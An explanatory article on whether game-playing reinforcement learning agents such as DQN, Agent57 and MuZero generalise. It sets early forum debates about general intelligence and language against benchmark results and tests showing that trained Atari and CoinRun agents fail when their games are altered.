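# Game-playing AI, language models and generality: does learning from pixels transfer?

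## The two claims and what "transfer" can mean

Game-playing AI research builds programs that play games, from backgammon and chess to video games. Games are convenient test beds because the score measures skill and a program can lose a million times without harming anyone. Many of these programs learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions followed by higher reward become more likely. A separate line of research produced language models, which learn from large amounts of text and now run chatbots and software agents. Both lines of research face the question of transfer, which is how far something learned on one task helps with another. Anyone who treats a high game score as a sign of general intelligence needs to know how far the program's learning transfers.

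The question became a dispute in 2015. That February, the London company Google DeepMind presented an agent (a program that acts in an environment) that had learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, called it the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent". They hoped such technology would one day let people ask the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. The Atari agent could not have understood that request, because it had not learned English.

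### The Atari agent as an early general intelligence

Jacob Cannell, a writer on the discussion forum LessWrong, gave one of the boldest readings of the Atari result. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) contrasts two views of the brain. Evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides and Tooby describe the mind as a collection of specialised programs, each evolved for a job such as recognising faces. In Cannell's view, people learn nearly all of their mental abilities from experience, and the genome supplies the machinery for learning and reward, a rough starting layout and a few simple inborn circuits.

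Some of the evidence came from animals and people whose brain regions had taken on unusual roles. In a 2000 experiment, researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes into the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that region came to process vision, though less well than the normal visual region does. Some blind people navigate by clicking and listening for echoes, and brain scans show that they use "visual" regions to do it. Cannell added the recent successes of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, on vision, speech, some language tasks and Atari. On this view, the evidence suggested that a simple starting design plus general learning was a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and perhaps the only one. The same learner would become a visual system if trained on images, a speech recogniser if trained on speech, and "a little gamer agent"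 if trained on Atari.

In a separate forum thread, Cannell went further and called the Atari agent the most successful early precursor of AGI at the time. One critic found this far-fetched, arguing that researchers had been combining neural networks with reinforcement learning since TD-Gammon, an older backgammon program, and that the Atari agent was a bigger version with a more glamorous task. Cannell answered that the agent learned a wide variety of tasks, many to above human level, with only a few million artificial neurons.

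A commenter under *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* objected more specifically that the agent had learned a good mapping from short windows of video frames to button presses. This was enough for games of hand-eye coordination, where a computer also benefits from having no bodily delay, but the agent failed badly at any game that required planning more than a few frames ahead. Cannell largely accepted this, admitted having claimed more than the evidence supported, and agreed that the agent had no general memory system. This concession gives up most of the case that the trained agent is general, though the learning method might still be.

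### Does language need machinery of its own?

The same forum argument also covered language. Critics pointed out that every human culture develops language, that damage to particular brain areas tends to impair speech, and that most people who start a new language after about the age of ten never speak it like a native. To them, this suggested that people are born with brain structures for language. Cannell replied that the language areas look much like the rest of the cortex under a microscope. Cannell also argued that slow recovery after brain damage proved little, since a child takes about a decade to learn language and relearning it should take at least as long.

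One critic asked why parrots beat cats at language tasks when cats have much larger brains. Cannell offered to bet that parrots would turn out to have more neurons in the relevant region, then cited a research abstract reporting that bird forebrains pack neurons two to eight times as densely as primate cortex. The critic agreed that this made sense but asked about chimpanzees, which have more cortical neurons than parrots and seem to do worse. Cannell replied that other factors matter too, such as how long each species goes on learning. So neuron counts did not settle the question, and the evidence on signing chimpanzees is poor anyway.

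*Research Discussions*, a set of notes on a Stanford University website, summarises a position between these two. Deacon argues that children need no inborn universal grammar, because languages evolved to fit what human brains find natural, so a child learning by trial and error gets a high share of guesses right. If Deacon is right, general learning is enough for a child, but the same language might be harder to guess for a machine without the human brain's biases.

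The engineering version of the dispute matters more for AI. The critic who used the parrot example also argued that researchers tune every deep learning system to its task. They use different networks for images and for sound, and few people have the skill to choose the settings well. On this view, progress would come from better vision networks and from better language networks with a structure suited to the nested phrases of human sentences. Better neural networks in general would contribute very little.

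### Language as the next step

Meanwhile, several leading researchers named language as the next target. In December 2015, the Stanford computer scientist and linguist Christopher Manning collected their statements in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, written for language researchers, some of whom were nervous. According to Manning, Yann LeCun, the director of Facebook's AI laboratory, said at the opening of its Paris branch that "the next big step for Deep Learning is natural language understanding". Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, had picked out text and video in a public question session in November 2014. He said he would be disappointed if, in five years, no system could watch a YouTube video and tell the story of what happened in it. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, told a workshop panel that language processing was like a rabbit in the headlights,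 waiting for deep learning to flatten it.

Michael Jordan, a prominent machine learning researcher, also put language first. Asked how to spend a billion dollars on research, Jordan chose a NASA-sized programme on language. But Jordan doubted that deep learning would succeed there, because its results were weaker on language than on vision and because feeding huge amounts of data to a black-box learner seemed less promising for language.

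Manning agreed about the results. Deep learning had cut errors in speech and object recognition by a quarter or a half in one step, but it had produced no similar gains in the harder parts of language processing. It might never do so, if such large gains were possible only with raw signals like sound and images. Most of the gains on language had come from word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. Word vectors are useful, but they involve little of the layered learning that gives deep learning its name. Manning was much less convinced by Jordan's doubt about black-box learning, and saw promise in the new translation systems that learned from end to end. But Manning thought that the problems peculiar to language would remain and that people who understood language would have to design the systems. One of the main problems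 was compositionality, which is how a reader works out the meaning of a new sentence from the meanings of its parts.

This discussion mixes two different claims. The *gap claim* is that language is what people still do better than machines. The *design claim* is that general learning methods will not close that gap without something built for language.

LeCun and Hinton clearly thought language was unsolved, which fits the gap claim. But their statements don't support the design claim, because both expected deep learning to make the next advance. Cannell, the Atari enthusiast, could have agreed with them on both points, having called language perhaps the most computationally demanding thing that people learn. The forum critic who wanted special networks for sentences held the design claim outright, and Jordan leaned towards it. Manning is harder to place, because he was sympathetic to general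 learning but sure that it would need designers who knew language.

The two claims also call for different evidence. Comparing people and machines on the same language tasks can test the gap claim, and the answer can change from one year to the next. Testing the design claim means training a learner that contains nothing made for language and seeing how far it gets. That requires some agreement on what counts as "made for language". Hand-written grammar rules clearly count. Training text should not, at least in an argument with Cannell, whose thesis is that data shapes a general learner. A network design that engineers first chose because it worked on text, but that later worked equally well on images, would be a borderline case.

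### Policies, weights and the cost of practice

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its input into an action, such as moving left when the ball is falling on the left. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, that hold what it has learned. Training changes the weights. After training, they stay fixed, and the agent responds to the same input in the same way, apart from any built-in randomness.

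Researchers can set the weights randomly and train on the task from the start, as DeepMind did with Atari. Or they can begin with *pretraining*, which is training on a large, general body of data, such as text or video, before any training on the task.

*Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. In a sharp exchange under Cannell's essay, a commenter called V_V complained that deep learning needed days of continuous simulated play to get good Atari scores, and a million pairs of sentences to translate worse than a person, while people manage with far less. Cannell thought days of play extremely impressive. The agent passed human level on some games by its third day of play, whereas people come to Atari with years of practice using their eyes and hands, and the games are designed to suit them. Cannell doubted that a child would reach the standard of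 a professional games tester in a few days. V_V continued to compare hours of actual play, and by that measure people learn faster.

Both were right, because they counted practice from different starting points. People need less practice than the agent if you count from their first game, but they have had vastly more if you count from birth. Kumaran and Hassabis made the same point about Breakout, which people pick up quickly because they already know how to bounce a ball off a wall. Cannell's defence of the agent's slowness therefore also reveals a limitation, since it relies on people bringing skill from elsewhere, an ability the Atari agent had not demonstrated.

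A dispute in the same comments about parity went the same way. The parity of a string of ones and zeros is whether the number of ones is even or odd. A critic claimed that an ordinary person could learn the rule from a few examples, while no neural network had learned it efficiently. Cannell objected that such a person already has the idea of even and odd, so the fair comparison is with an infant. Another commenter then got a small network to learn parity on a laptop in a few minutes, but only after a lot of tuning, and conceded that the method was doing no better than brute-force search. Soon afterwards DeepMind researchers published a network that solved the problem, and the critic raised their estimate of how general neural networks are.

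### Three things that can carry over

"Does it transfer?" has at least three meanings, and a system can transfer in one sense but not another. Suppose an agent that has learned Breakout is then given Pong, in which two paddles at the sides of the screen move up and down and a player scores when the opponent misses the ball. We call the learning program *L* and the weights it produces after training on Breakout *L*(Breakout).

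**Transfer of method** means that the same learning program works on a new task when retrained from scratch. The researcher deletes *L*(Breakout), runs *L* on Pong with the same settings, and checks whether *L*(Pong) plays well. If it does, the program is general, but each player it produces may still be narrow. The Breakout player still cannot play Pong, and the Pong player has learned nothing from Breakout. Kumaran and Hassabis claimed transfer in this sense when they reported using the same network design and settings for all their games. Cannell's remark about the little gamer agent is also about the method.

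Good results across many different games count in the method's favour, especially if the researchers fixed the settings before looking at most of those games. It counts against the method if researchers have to retune it for each new game, or if it fails on a whole class of games however long it trains. The complaint about planning ahead was evidence of that last kind.

**Transfer of weights** means that a network trained on some tasks does better on a new one, with little or no further training. Here the researcher keeps *L*(Breakout) and tests it on Pong. With no extra practice it will probably play badly, since the paddle now moves along a different axis and there is an opponent. A gentler test is to train it on Pong for an hour and compare it with a control, a network of the same design that starts from random weights and trains for the same time. If the Breakout network scores higher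 than the control, or reaches a given score sooner, its earlier training helped. It may instead learn more slowly, because what it learned from Breakout interferes with learning Pong. This is called negative transfer.

A network's head start on a new game might come from knowing how balls bounce or merely from recognising a small bright square. An experimenter can find out which by recolouring the ball in one test and, in another, keeping its original colour but making it curve. If recolouring alone removes the head start, the network had carried over the ball's appearance and very little about the game. Developers pretrain models on large amounts of text or video in the hope of a similar head start on almost any other task.

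**Adaptation in context** means that a system works out a new task while doing it, with its weights unchanged. Suppose a researcher freezes an agent's weights and lets it play Pong for ten minutes. In the first rally it moves the paddle the wrong way, but by the fifth it has stopped doing so. Since the weights are the same, the improvement must come from some record of the earlier rallies that feeds into the next decision. The action depends on the current screen, *s*, and the history of play so far, *h*, and play improves as *h* grows. The 2015 agent had almost no *h* because it chose each move from a short window of frames. With its weights frozen, it could not use in the second minute what it had discovered in the first.

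If an agent's score climbs during play in an *unseen game*, one that was not in its training data, while its weights stay fixed, that is evidence of adaptation in context. The evidence is stronger if the score no longer climbs when the experimenter wipes the record of play between rallies. A flat score is evidence against adaptation in context. An agent that plays well from the opening serve has shown transfer of weights instead, but if Pong was in its training data, it may simply have memorized the game.

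The ability to adapt can itself come from training. Another commenter under Cannell's essay observed that a learner whose surroundings have changed before may adjust much faster the next time, because it has already learned to change its behaviour when conditions change. For example, an agent trained on a thousand ball games in which the controls keep switching may store in its weights a routine for testing the paddle before relying on it. It would then adapt to Pong even with those weights frozen. The commenter also noted that if conditions change back after the learner adjusts, and it is penalised for having adjusted, it learns to carry on as before the next time they change.

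## How a program learns a game from pixels

DeepMind trained its 2015 Atari agent, the *deep Q-network* (DQN), from scratch on each of 49 games, so the experiment tested whether the same learning method worked across games. What the results show about generality depends on how the program learns, how good its scores were and how much the games have in common.

### From the screen to the joystick

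The Atari 2600 console draws 60 frames a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 pixels, keeps only the brightness, and stacks the four latest frames into one input for its network. In Breakout, one frame shows the ball's position, and four in a row also show its direction and speed.

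The stack passes through three convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge, wherever it appears. The first layer has 32 filters, each covering 8 by 8 pixels. The next two have 64 filters each and combine simple patterns into larger ones. A layer of 512 units then combines information from the whole screen, and the last layer has one output for each joystick action that does something in the game. The network has about 1.7 million weights and no built-in knowledge of balls, paddles or ghosts.

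Each output, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the total reward the program can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as it can afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The program's policy is to take the action with the highest value. During training it also moves at random some of the time, because otherwise it would never find out that it had wrongly rated an action as poor. All of its moves are random at first, and the share then falls to one in ten.

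### One update, with numbers

Nobody tells the program the correct values, so it corrects each estimate using the reward it receives and its own estimate for the next situation. If action *a* in situation *s* brings reward *r* and leads to situation *s*′, the target for *Q*(*s*, *a*) is

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

The maximum is over all actions *a*′ available in the new situation. The discount γ (gamma) is 0.99 in DQN, so a reward loses one per cent of its value for each step of delay.

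Suppose the ball in Breakout is about to hit a brick and the network rates moving the paddle left at 3.2. The paddle moves left, the brick breaks and *r* is 1. In the new situation, the network rates left at 2.4, right at 2.9 and staying still at 3.0. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so the old estimate was too low by 0.77. Training squares this error, which gives 0.59, and adjusts all the weights slightly to shrink it. If the adjustment closes a tenth of the gap, the network now rates moving left at about 3.28.

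The step before the brick broke brought no reward, but its target also rises because it includes 0.99 times the best value in the next situation. Over many updates, value spreads back from the brick to the earlier moves that kept the ball in play. The 0.99 discount limits how far it spreads. DQN repeats each action for four frames, so it makes 15 decisions a second. A reward 100 decisions away, or about seven seconds, keeps 37% of its value, while one 1,000 decisions away, or just over a minute, keeps less than 0.01%.

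Researchers already knew that this kind of learning tends to be unstable with a neural network, and DQN has two parts that stabilize it. The first is a *replay memory*, which stores the last million steps of play. The program trains on random samples of these steps instead of the latest frames, which are nearly identical. If the ball spent a while on the left, training on those frames alone would fit the network's weights to the left side of the screen. Kumaran and Hassabis report that DQN did far worse without the replay memory.

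The second part is a *target network*, an older copy of the network, which supplies the values of *s*′. Without it, raising the 3.2 in the example would also raise the 3.0, because the screens before and after the brick breaks look almost the same. That would raise the target, and then the estimate again. The older copy keeps the target fixed for thousands of updates, until the program refreshes the copy.

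### The results on 49 games

DQN beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of the 49 games, according to Kumaran and Hassabis. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and broke the bricks from there. Each game took 12 to 14 days of training on one graphics processor, in which DQN played about 38 days' worth of the game.

The comparison with people rests on one professional games tester. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, quotes the conditions: about two hours of practice on each game, then around 20 attempts of up to five minutes, with no sound and no pausing. Since a point in one game is worth nothing in another, DeepMind put all the scores on a common scale, on which random play gets 0% and the tester gets 100%:

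human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's normalised score is therefore 100 × 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%. These are some of the results that Nair and colleagues list:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,256.9 | 17,297.6 | 42,684.1 | 2,539% |
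| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 15,693.4 | 2,311.0 | 13% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 1,787.6 | 3% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,366.7 | 0 | 0% |

DQN beat the tester on 23 of the 49 games. On five games, including Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, it scored below 10%. Its huge percentage on Video Pinball is mostly an artefact of the formula, which divides DQN's lead over random play by the tester's lead over random play. The tester barely beat random play on that game, so the divisor is very small. DQN's actual score was about two and a half times that of random play.

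The tester also sets a fairly low standard for "human-level" play on Atari, that of a capable person who has played for two hours. Grace searched online for high scores in a few of the games and found better ones than the tester's. On the same scale, human world records average 123,000%, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compared with about 11,000% for LBC, a much later and stronger agent than DQN.

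Nair and colleagues also tested how much DQN relied on familiar positions. The emulator, the software that imitates the console, is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same result and an agent could do well by repeating a memorised sequence. The researchers therefore started DQN from 100 points in a human professional's games. It beat the human on 15 games instead of 23, and on seven it did worse than random play. These runs could last 30 minutes instead of five, which may explain some of the drop. But DQN clearly had trouble with positions it would not have reached by itself, even in games it had practised for weeks.

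Nair and colleagues' own version, which ran 100 copies of the game at once, held up much better. They thought this was probably because it had seen many more situations.

### What the designers supplied

The games came from the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013) built for testing general agents. They wanted games that were varied, interesting in their own right, and made by outsiders, so that no researcher could have shaped them to suit a method. They also proposed that researchers adjust a program on a few games, then test it once on games it has never played. One of their own programs, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games used for adjustment and much worse on the others.

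DQN's fixed settings count in the method's favour, but the agent also had help from the environment in every game. A few lines of code written for each game read the score and turned each change into a reward. The environment also detected when a game had ended and started a new one, so the agent could practise the opening thousands of times. The agent chose from a fixed set of at most 18 actions, which were the joystick positions with and without the button pressed.

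Timing also helped DQN. The emulator stopped while the network computed its next move, so no game time passed while it chose. In most of the games, a good move earns a reward within seconds, which suits a discount factor of 0.99.

In Montezuma's Revenge, one of these conditions fails. The player has to climb down ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key before scoring anything, and random moves almost never get that far. If the program never sees a reward, every target is close to 0 + 0.99 × 0, and it has nothing to learn from. In Skiing, the player gets the reward only at the end of the run, including a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the program has to connect the result with a turn it made long before.

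### Agent57

In 2020, DeepMind presented a program that beat the human baseline on all 57 games in what had become the standard Atari set. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, dealt with the problem of missing rewards by adding a bonus for novelty. The agent learns from

total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

The bonus is large when the screen looks unlike anything seen earlier in the current attempt, and larger still if it is also unusual compared with all of training. The program therefore earns a bonus for reaching a new room in Montezuma's Revenge even when the game gives no points. The number β sets how much novelty counts, and when β = 0 only the score counts.

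However, curiosity can conflict with scoring points. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues illustrate this with a room that is empty except for one coin, where picking up the coin ends the attempt. An agent seeking points should walk straight to the coin, while one seeking novelty should avoid it and visit every other square. A single network that estimated the value of both points and novelty did badly when the novelty bonus was large, so Agent57 uses a separate network for each. On Surround, a game with a similar conflict, this change alone raised the score from the level of random play to nearly the maximum.

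Skiing needs a higher discount factor. At γ = 0.9999, a reward 1,000 decisions away keeps 90% of its value, and an earlier DeepMind agent beat the human baseline on Skiing with that setting. But that setting made learning very unstable across the full set of games. Agent57 therefore trains 32 policies, each with its own combination of β and γ, and a *meta-controller* chooses one at the start of each attempt, favouring those that have scored well recently. On Skiing, the meta-controller soon settled on a high discount factor.

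The program did some of the tuning itself, although people had chosen the 32 combinations. This partly answers the critic who complained in 2015 that deep learning works only when skilled people tune it to each task.

Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames each, which is more than two and a half years of continuous play. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor called MEME that needs far less play. On the game Alien, MEME averaged about 41,000 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 averaged about 3,100 after a billion.

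### Searching with rules, given or learned

An older line of research pursued generality by giving programs the rules of each game. In the General Game Playing competition, which the Stanford computer scientist Michael Genesereth and colleagues started in 2005, each program receives a game's rules in a formal language shortly before it has to play. It can then work out what each move would lead to and search for a good sequence of moves. The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) later took a similar approach to simple arcade games. In its planning contests, programs get a simulator in which they can try out moves before making them.

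Bellemare and colleagues also tested this approach on Atari, using software that can save a game and return to it, so a program can try a move, see the result and go back. One second of play has 60 frames with 18 possible actions at each, which gives about 10<sup>75</sup> sequences, too many to check. A plain search could look only about a third of a second ahead. A method called UCT did better by spending most of its simulations on the moves that looked promising so far. The search methods beat every learning program in the study on 49 of 55 games. In Asterix, UCT scored 290,700, compared with 987 for the best learning program.

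Searching took about 15 seconds per decision, so a five-minute game could take 15 hours. But the program needed no practice, and could play a new game well at the first attempt if it had a perfect simulator. DQN had no simulator and had to learn what its actions did by trial and error. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of ability at the other, and learning without a simulator is closer to what Cannell and others meant when they called the Atari agent general.

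DeepMind's MuZero learns a *world model*, an internal account of how its surroundings change, and uses it to plan. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero turns the screen or board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each action MuZero considers, the model computes the next hidden state, the expected reward, which actions look promising from there and how good the position is. By repeating this, MuZero can search several moves ahead without trying them in the real game. The model only has to predict the quantities that matter for choosing a move, not what the screen will look like.

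MuZero was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on Atari. One method therefore covered both fast video games and board games that depend on precise calculation, a much wider range than the 2015 result covered.

But MuZero performed less evenly across games than Agent57. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared the two on the 57 games. MuZero had the higher average score, 5,662% against 4,766%, but it beat the human baseline on only 51 games and did no better than random play on Venture. When each game's score is capped at 100%, the human baseline, MuZero averages 90% and Agent57 averages 100%. The capped average is the better guide to generality because a very high score on one game can't make up for learning nothing on another.

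### Learning from two hours of play

Sample efficiency has improved a great deal since DQN. The usual test is Atari 100k, which limits an agent to 100,000 decisions per game. This is 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play, roughly as long as the tester practiced and about 1/500 of what DQN had. The test uses 26 games and excludes those that need advanced exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) started from BBF, a strong agent that is a much larger descendant of DQN. The learning target uses the maximum of the network's value estimates, which tends to be too high when data is scarce. If three actions are all worth 3.0 but the network estimates them at 2.5, 3.0 and 3.6, the maximum is 3.6, and the error of 0.6 goes into the target. Feigenbaum and colleagues trained five networks and averaged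 their estimates, which cancels some of the errors.

Each agent's score is its interquartile mean, the average after discarding the top and bottom quarters of the results, on a scale where the human baseline is 1. The five networks together scored 0.96 and ordinary BBF scored 0.84. A single network of about the same total size as the five scored 0.72, so extra size alone lowered the score. The five networks took about eight times as much computing as BBF. To save computing, all the agents trained less intensively than BBF does at its best, so the five networks could probably score higher than 0.96.

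Other agents learn a world model and practise inside it. One of them, EfficientZero V2, also searches with its model at every step. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes it as the best on Atari 100k at that time. In the comparison in *DyMoDreamer* (2025), an agent called DIAMOND has a mean score of 146% but a median of only 37%, so the mean hides scores far below the human baseline on half of the games. DyMoDreamer itself has a mean of 157% and a median of 71%.

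Freeway is an example of what remains difficult. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only by reaching the other side, which random moves almost never achieve in so little play. A person scores about 30. The world-model agent DreamerV3 scores 0, and the other four agents listed in *NASDAQ* (2026) average between 6 and 21.

Researchers are also making progress on the games that Atari 100k leaves out. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) introduces Wayfarer, an agent that discovers *options*, skills such as crossing a room that it can choose as a single decision. Wayfarer looks for features of the game that change slowly during play, such as which region the character is in. For each feature, it learns one skill that increases it and another that decreases it. Some slowly changing features, such as a countdown timer, are outside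 the agent's control, so Wayfarer concentrates on those its actions can affect.

Among agents that learn from a single stream of play, Wayfarer with one group of settings got the best results on ten especially hard Atari games. It gained most on games like Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Skills it had found in one part of a game also worked in parts it had not yet visited, which is a modest form of weight transfer, though only within a single game.

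In a May 2025 talk about work at the company Keen Technologies, John Carmack, the programmer known for the games Doom and Quake, criticised how researchers use Atari. Carmack objected that the emulator waits for the agent to act, while the real world carries on. Keen built a setup in which a camera watches a real screen and motors move a real joystick. This adds short delays, which people cope with easily but which make standard learning programs perform much worse. Carmack also argued that an agent should learn several games one after another and still be able to play the first ones at the end. The usual test doesn't require this, because training starts afresh for each game.

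### How far the method carries

Grace argued that a method that succeeds on the 57 games would probably work on the rest of the Atari 2600's hundreds of games. Bellemare and colleagues had drawn 50 of the 57 at random from 123 that met some basic conditions, such as having a single-player mode, and none of the conditions obviously favoured easy games. The main worry is that researchers had by then spent about eight years improving their methods on these same games, but Grace thought it unlikely that a different selection would have needed very different methods.

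The result also came sooner than experts expected. In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate was a 10% chance that beating professional testers on all Atari games would be feasible by 2021, and a 50% chance by 2026. Only about 20 people answered each version of the question. In 2020, Grace judged that the task was more likely than not already feasible.

There is strong evidence that learning methods transfer within a fairly broad family of tasks, from Breakout to Montezuma's Revenge and, with MuZero, to chess and Go. These games all have a clear score and a known set of actions, and a program can restart them at will. It is much harder to say how the same methods would do on a task with none of these features, such as planning a backpacking trip.

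The evidence for the trained players is much weaker. As MIT Technology Review pointed out when Agent57 appeared, it can learn any of the 57 games but has to retrain for each one. There were in effect 57 separate players, and the one trained on Skiing for 41 years of game time had no training on Breakout.

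## What happens when a trained player meets a changed game

A player trained on one game could still be general in a smaller way if it coped, using the same weights, when someone changed a colour, moved an object or altered a rule in that game. When researchers made such changes, the trained players usually did much worse, even when the change made the game easier.

### Why a small change can matter

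In Atari Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. Its paddle is therefore nearly always level with the ball, so a network can work out the ball's height from either one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work showing that trained agents use the opponent's paddle. If an experimenter hides the opponent or changes how it moves, the agents play worse. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the agents had not revealed this problem, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

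More practice at ordinary Pong would not fix this. Training adjusts the weights using only the screens the agent sees and the rewards that follow. Suppose one policy follows the ball and another follows the opponent's paddle. If both put the agent's paddle in the same place on every training screen, they earn the same reward, so no update favours the one that follows the ball. The policies differ only on screens where the opponent's paddle is not level with the ball, and ordinary Pong has very few of those. Likewise, if the ball is always white or a shield never moves, no update favours a policy that could handle a different colour or position. Learning accidental details of the training data instead of the general pattern is called *overfitting*.

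### Altering a familiar game

In an early test, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (*Schema Networks*, 2017) trained an agent called A3C on their own version of standard Breakout. A3C is a successor to DQN that learns from many copies of a game at once. The researchers then tested it on changed versions of the game without further training. It averaged 0.6 points when the paddle was a few pixels higher than usual, and 9.6 when there was a wall in the middle of the screen that the player had to aim around.

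The researchers' own program, a Schema Network, scored 41.4 and 35.2 on the same two versions. It learns small rules of cause and effect, such as "if the ball is next to a brick and moving towards it, a reward follows". Each rule lists conditions that must all hold, and any one of several rules can explain the same event. To choose its moves, the program finds the soonest reward that looks reachable and works backwards to the actions that would produce it. Moving the paddle changes which actions are best but not the rules, so the program can make a new plan without further learning.

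However, Schema Networks did not learn from pixels. They received a list of objects with their positions and types, which Kansky and colleagues assumed a separate vision system would supply. For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave A3C similar information as extra image channels. That raised its score with the higher paddle to 11.1 but didn't help with the middle wall, so the object data explains only part of the difference. A3C also trained for just 200,000 frames, about a thousandth of what DQN had. The researchers did not report its score on standard Breakout, so the results can't show how much skill it lost.

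Another of their tests avoids the worry about short training, because both programs trained until they stopped improving. In the training version, most brick colours earned a point, two colours lost one, and the colours were scattered at random. The researchers then put all the bricks that earned points on one side and all the bricks that lost points on the other. Schema Networks aimed for the side that earned points and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference for either side, and averaged 1.6 with the object data and −3.8 without it.

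Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested agents on the alternative modes included in many Atari cartridges. The original game designers added these modes to entertain people, so they weren't devised by AI researchers to make an agent look bad. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games and then tested it on other modes. They compared its scores with those of a fresh network trained for 50 million frames on the new mode. They also tried *fine-tuning*, in which a network trained on the default mode trains for another 50 million frames on the new one.

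| Changed game | Default player, no practice | Fresh network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 753.6 | 1,033.5 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 | 4,104.6 |

DQN scored 31.4 on the default mode of Freeway. Its score halved in a mode where some cars sped up and slowed down, even though a policy of going up while avoiding cars would work in every mode. Tests at intervals during training on the default mode showed that DQN's scores in the busier modes rose at first and then fell, while its default-mode score kept improving, a pattern typical of overfitting.

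The old weights were often a good starting point for learning a new mode, even though the old policy failed on that mode without practice. Farebrother and colleagues had trained the original networks with two standard remedies for overfitting, switching off random parts of the network during training and penalising large weights. Without practice on the new mode, these remedies helped only a little. With practice, the networks beat fresh ones in every row of the table. Part of that lead comes from their longer training, 100 million frames in total. When a fresh network got 100 million frames on the new mode, it scored 32.8 on the first Freeway mode and 5,026.8 on Hero, slightly ahead of the fine-tuned networks, but only 7.5 in the heavier Freeway traffic and 55.2 on Breakout.

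### Making the games easier

A harder mode is an ambiguous test, because any player might do worse on it. Blüml and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by mostly making the games easier. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. In one version of Freeway, the cars stand still. In one version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts are gone, so the player can walk to the goal safely.

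The researchers tested several kinds of agent on these variations after each had trained on a normal game for 200 million frames. Most agents lost much of their skill. IMPALA, a DeepMind agent with a deeper network than DQN's, did best among those that learned from pixels, but lost more than half its score on 10 of 15 games. Its average across a larger set of variations still stayed above the human baseline because it had started far above it.

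About 130 people took the same kind of test. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. People improved on 13 of the 15 games and got clearly worse on only one, Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. They could learn while playing the variation, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. This may explain some of the human advantage, though crossing a road where the cars have stopped requires little new learning.

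Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects, as Schema Networks do. Colour changes barely affected these agents. Most changes to how the game worked still hurt them badly, although one design based on decision trees lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. So better perception removes some shortcuts, but an agent given a perfectly labelled opponent can still follow the opponent instead of the ball.

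### Holding levels back

These agents had all trained on a single version of their game. If narrow training was the problem, more variety should help. Researchers at OpenAI tested this with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a program generates the levels. The player starts at the left, avoids obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin at the far right.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, plus one agent with an unlimited supply. Every agent had 256 million steps of practice. The researchers then tested each on levels it had never seen, with no further training. These are the percentages of levels solved by agents using IMPALA's network design:

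| Training levels | Solved in training set | Solved among new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

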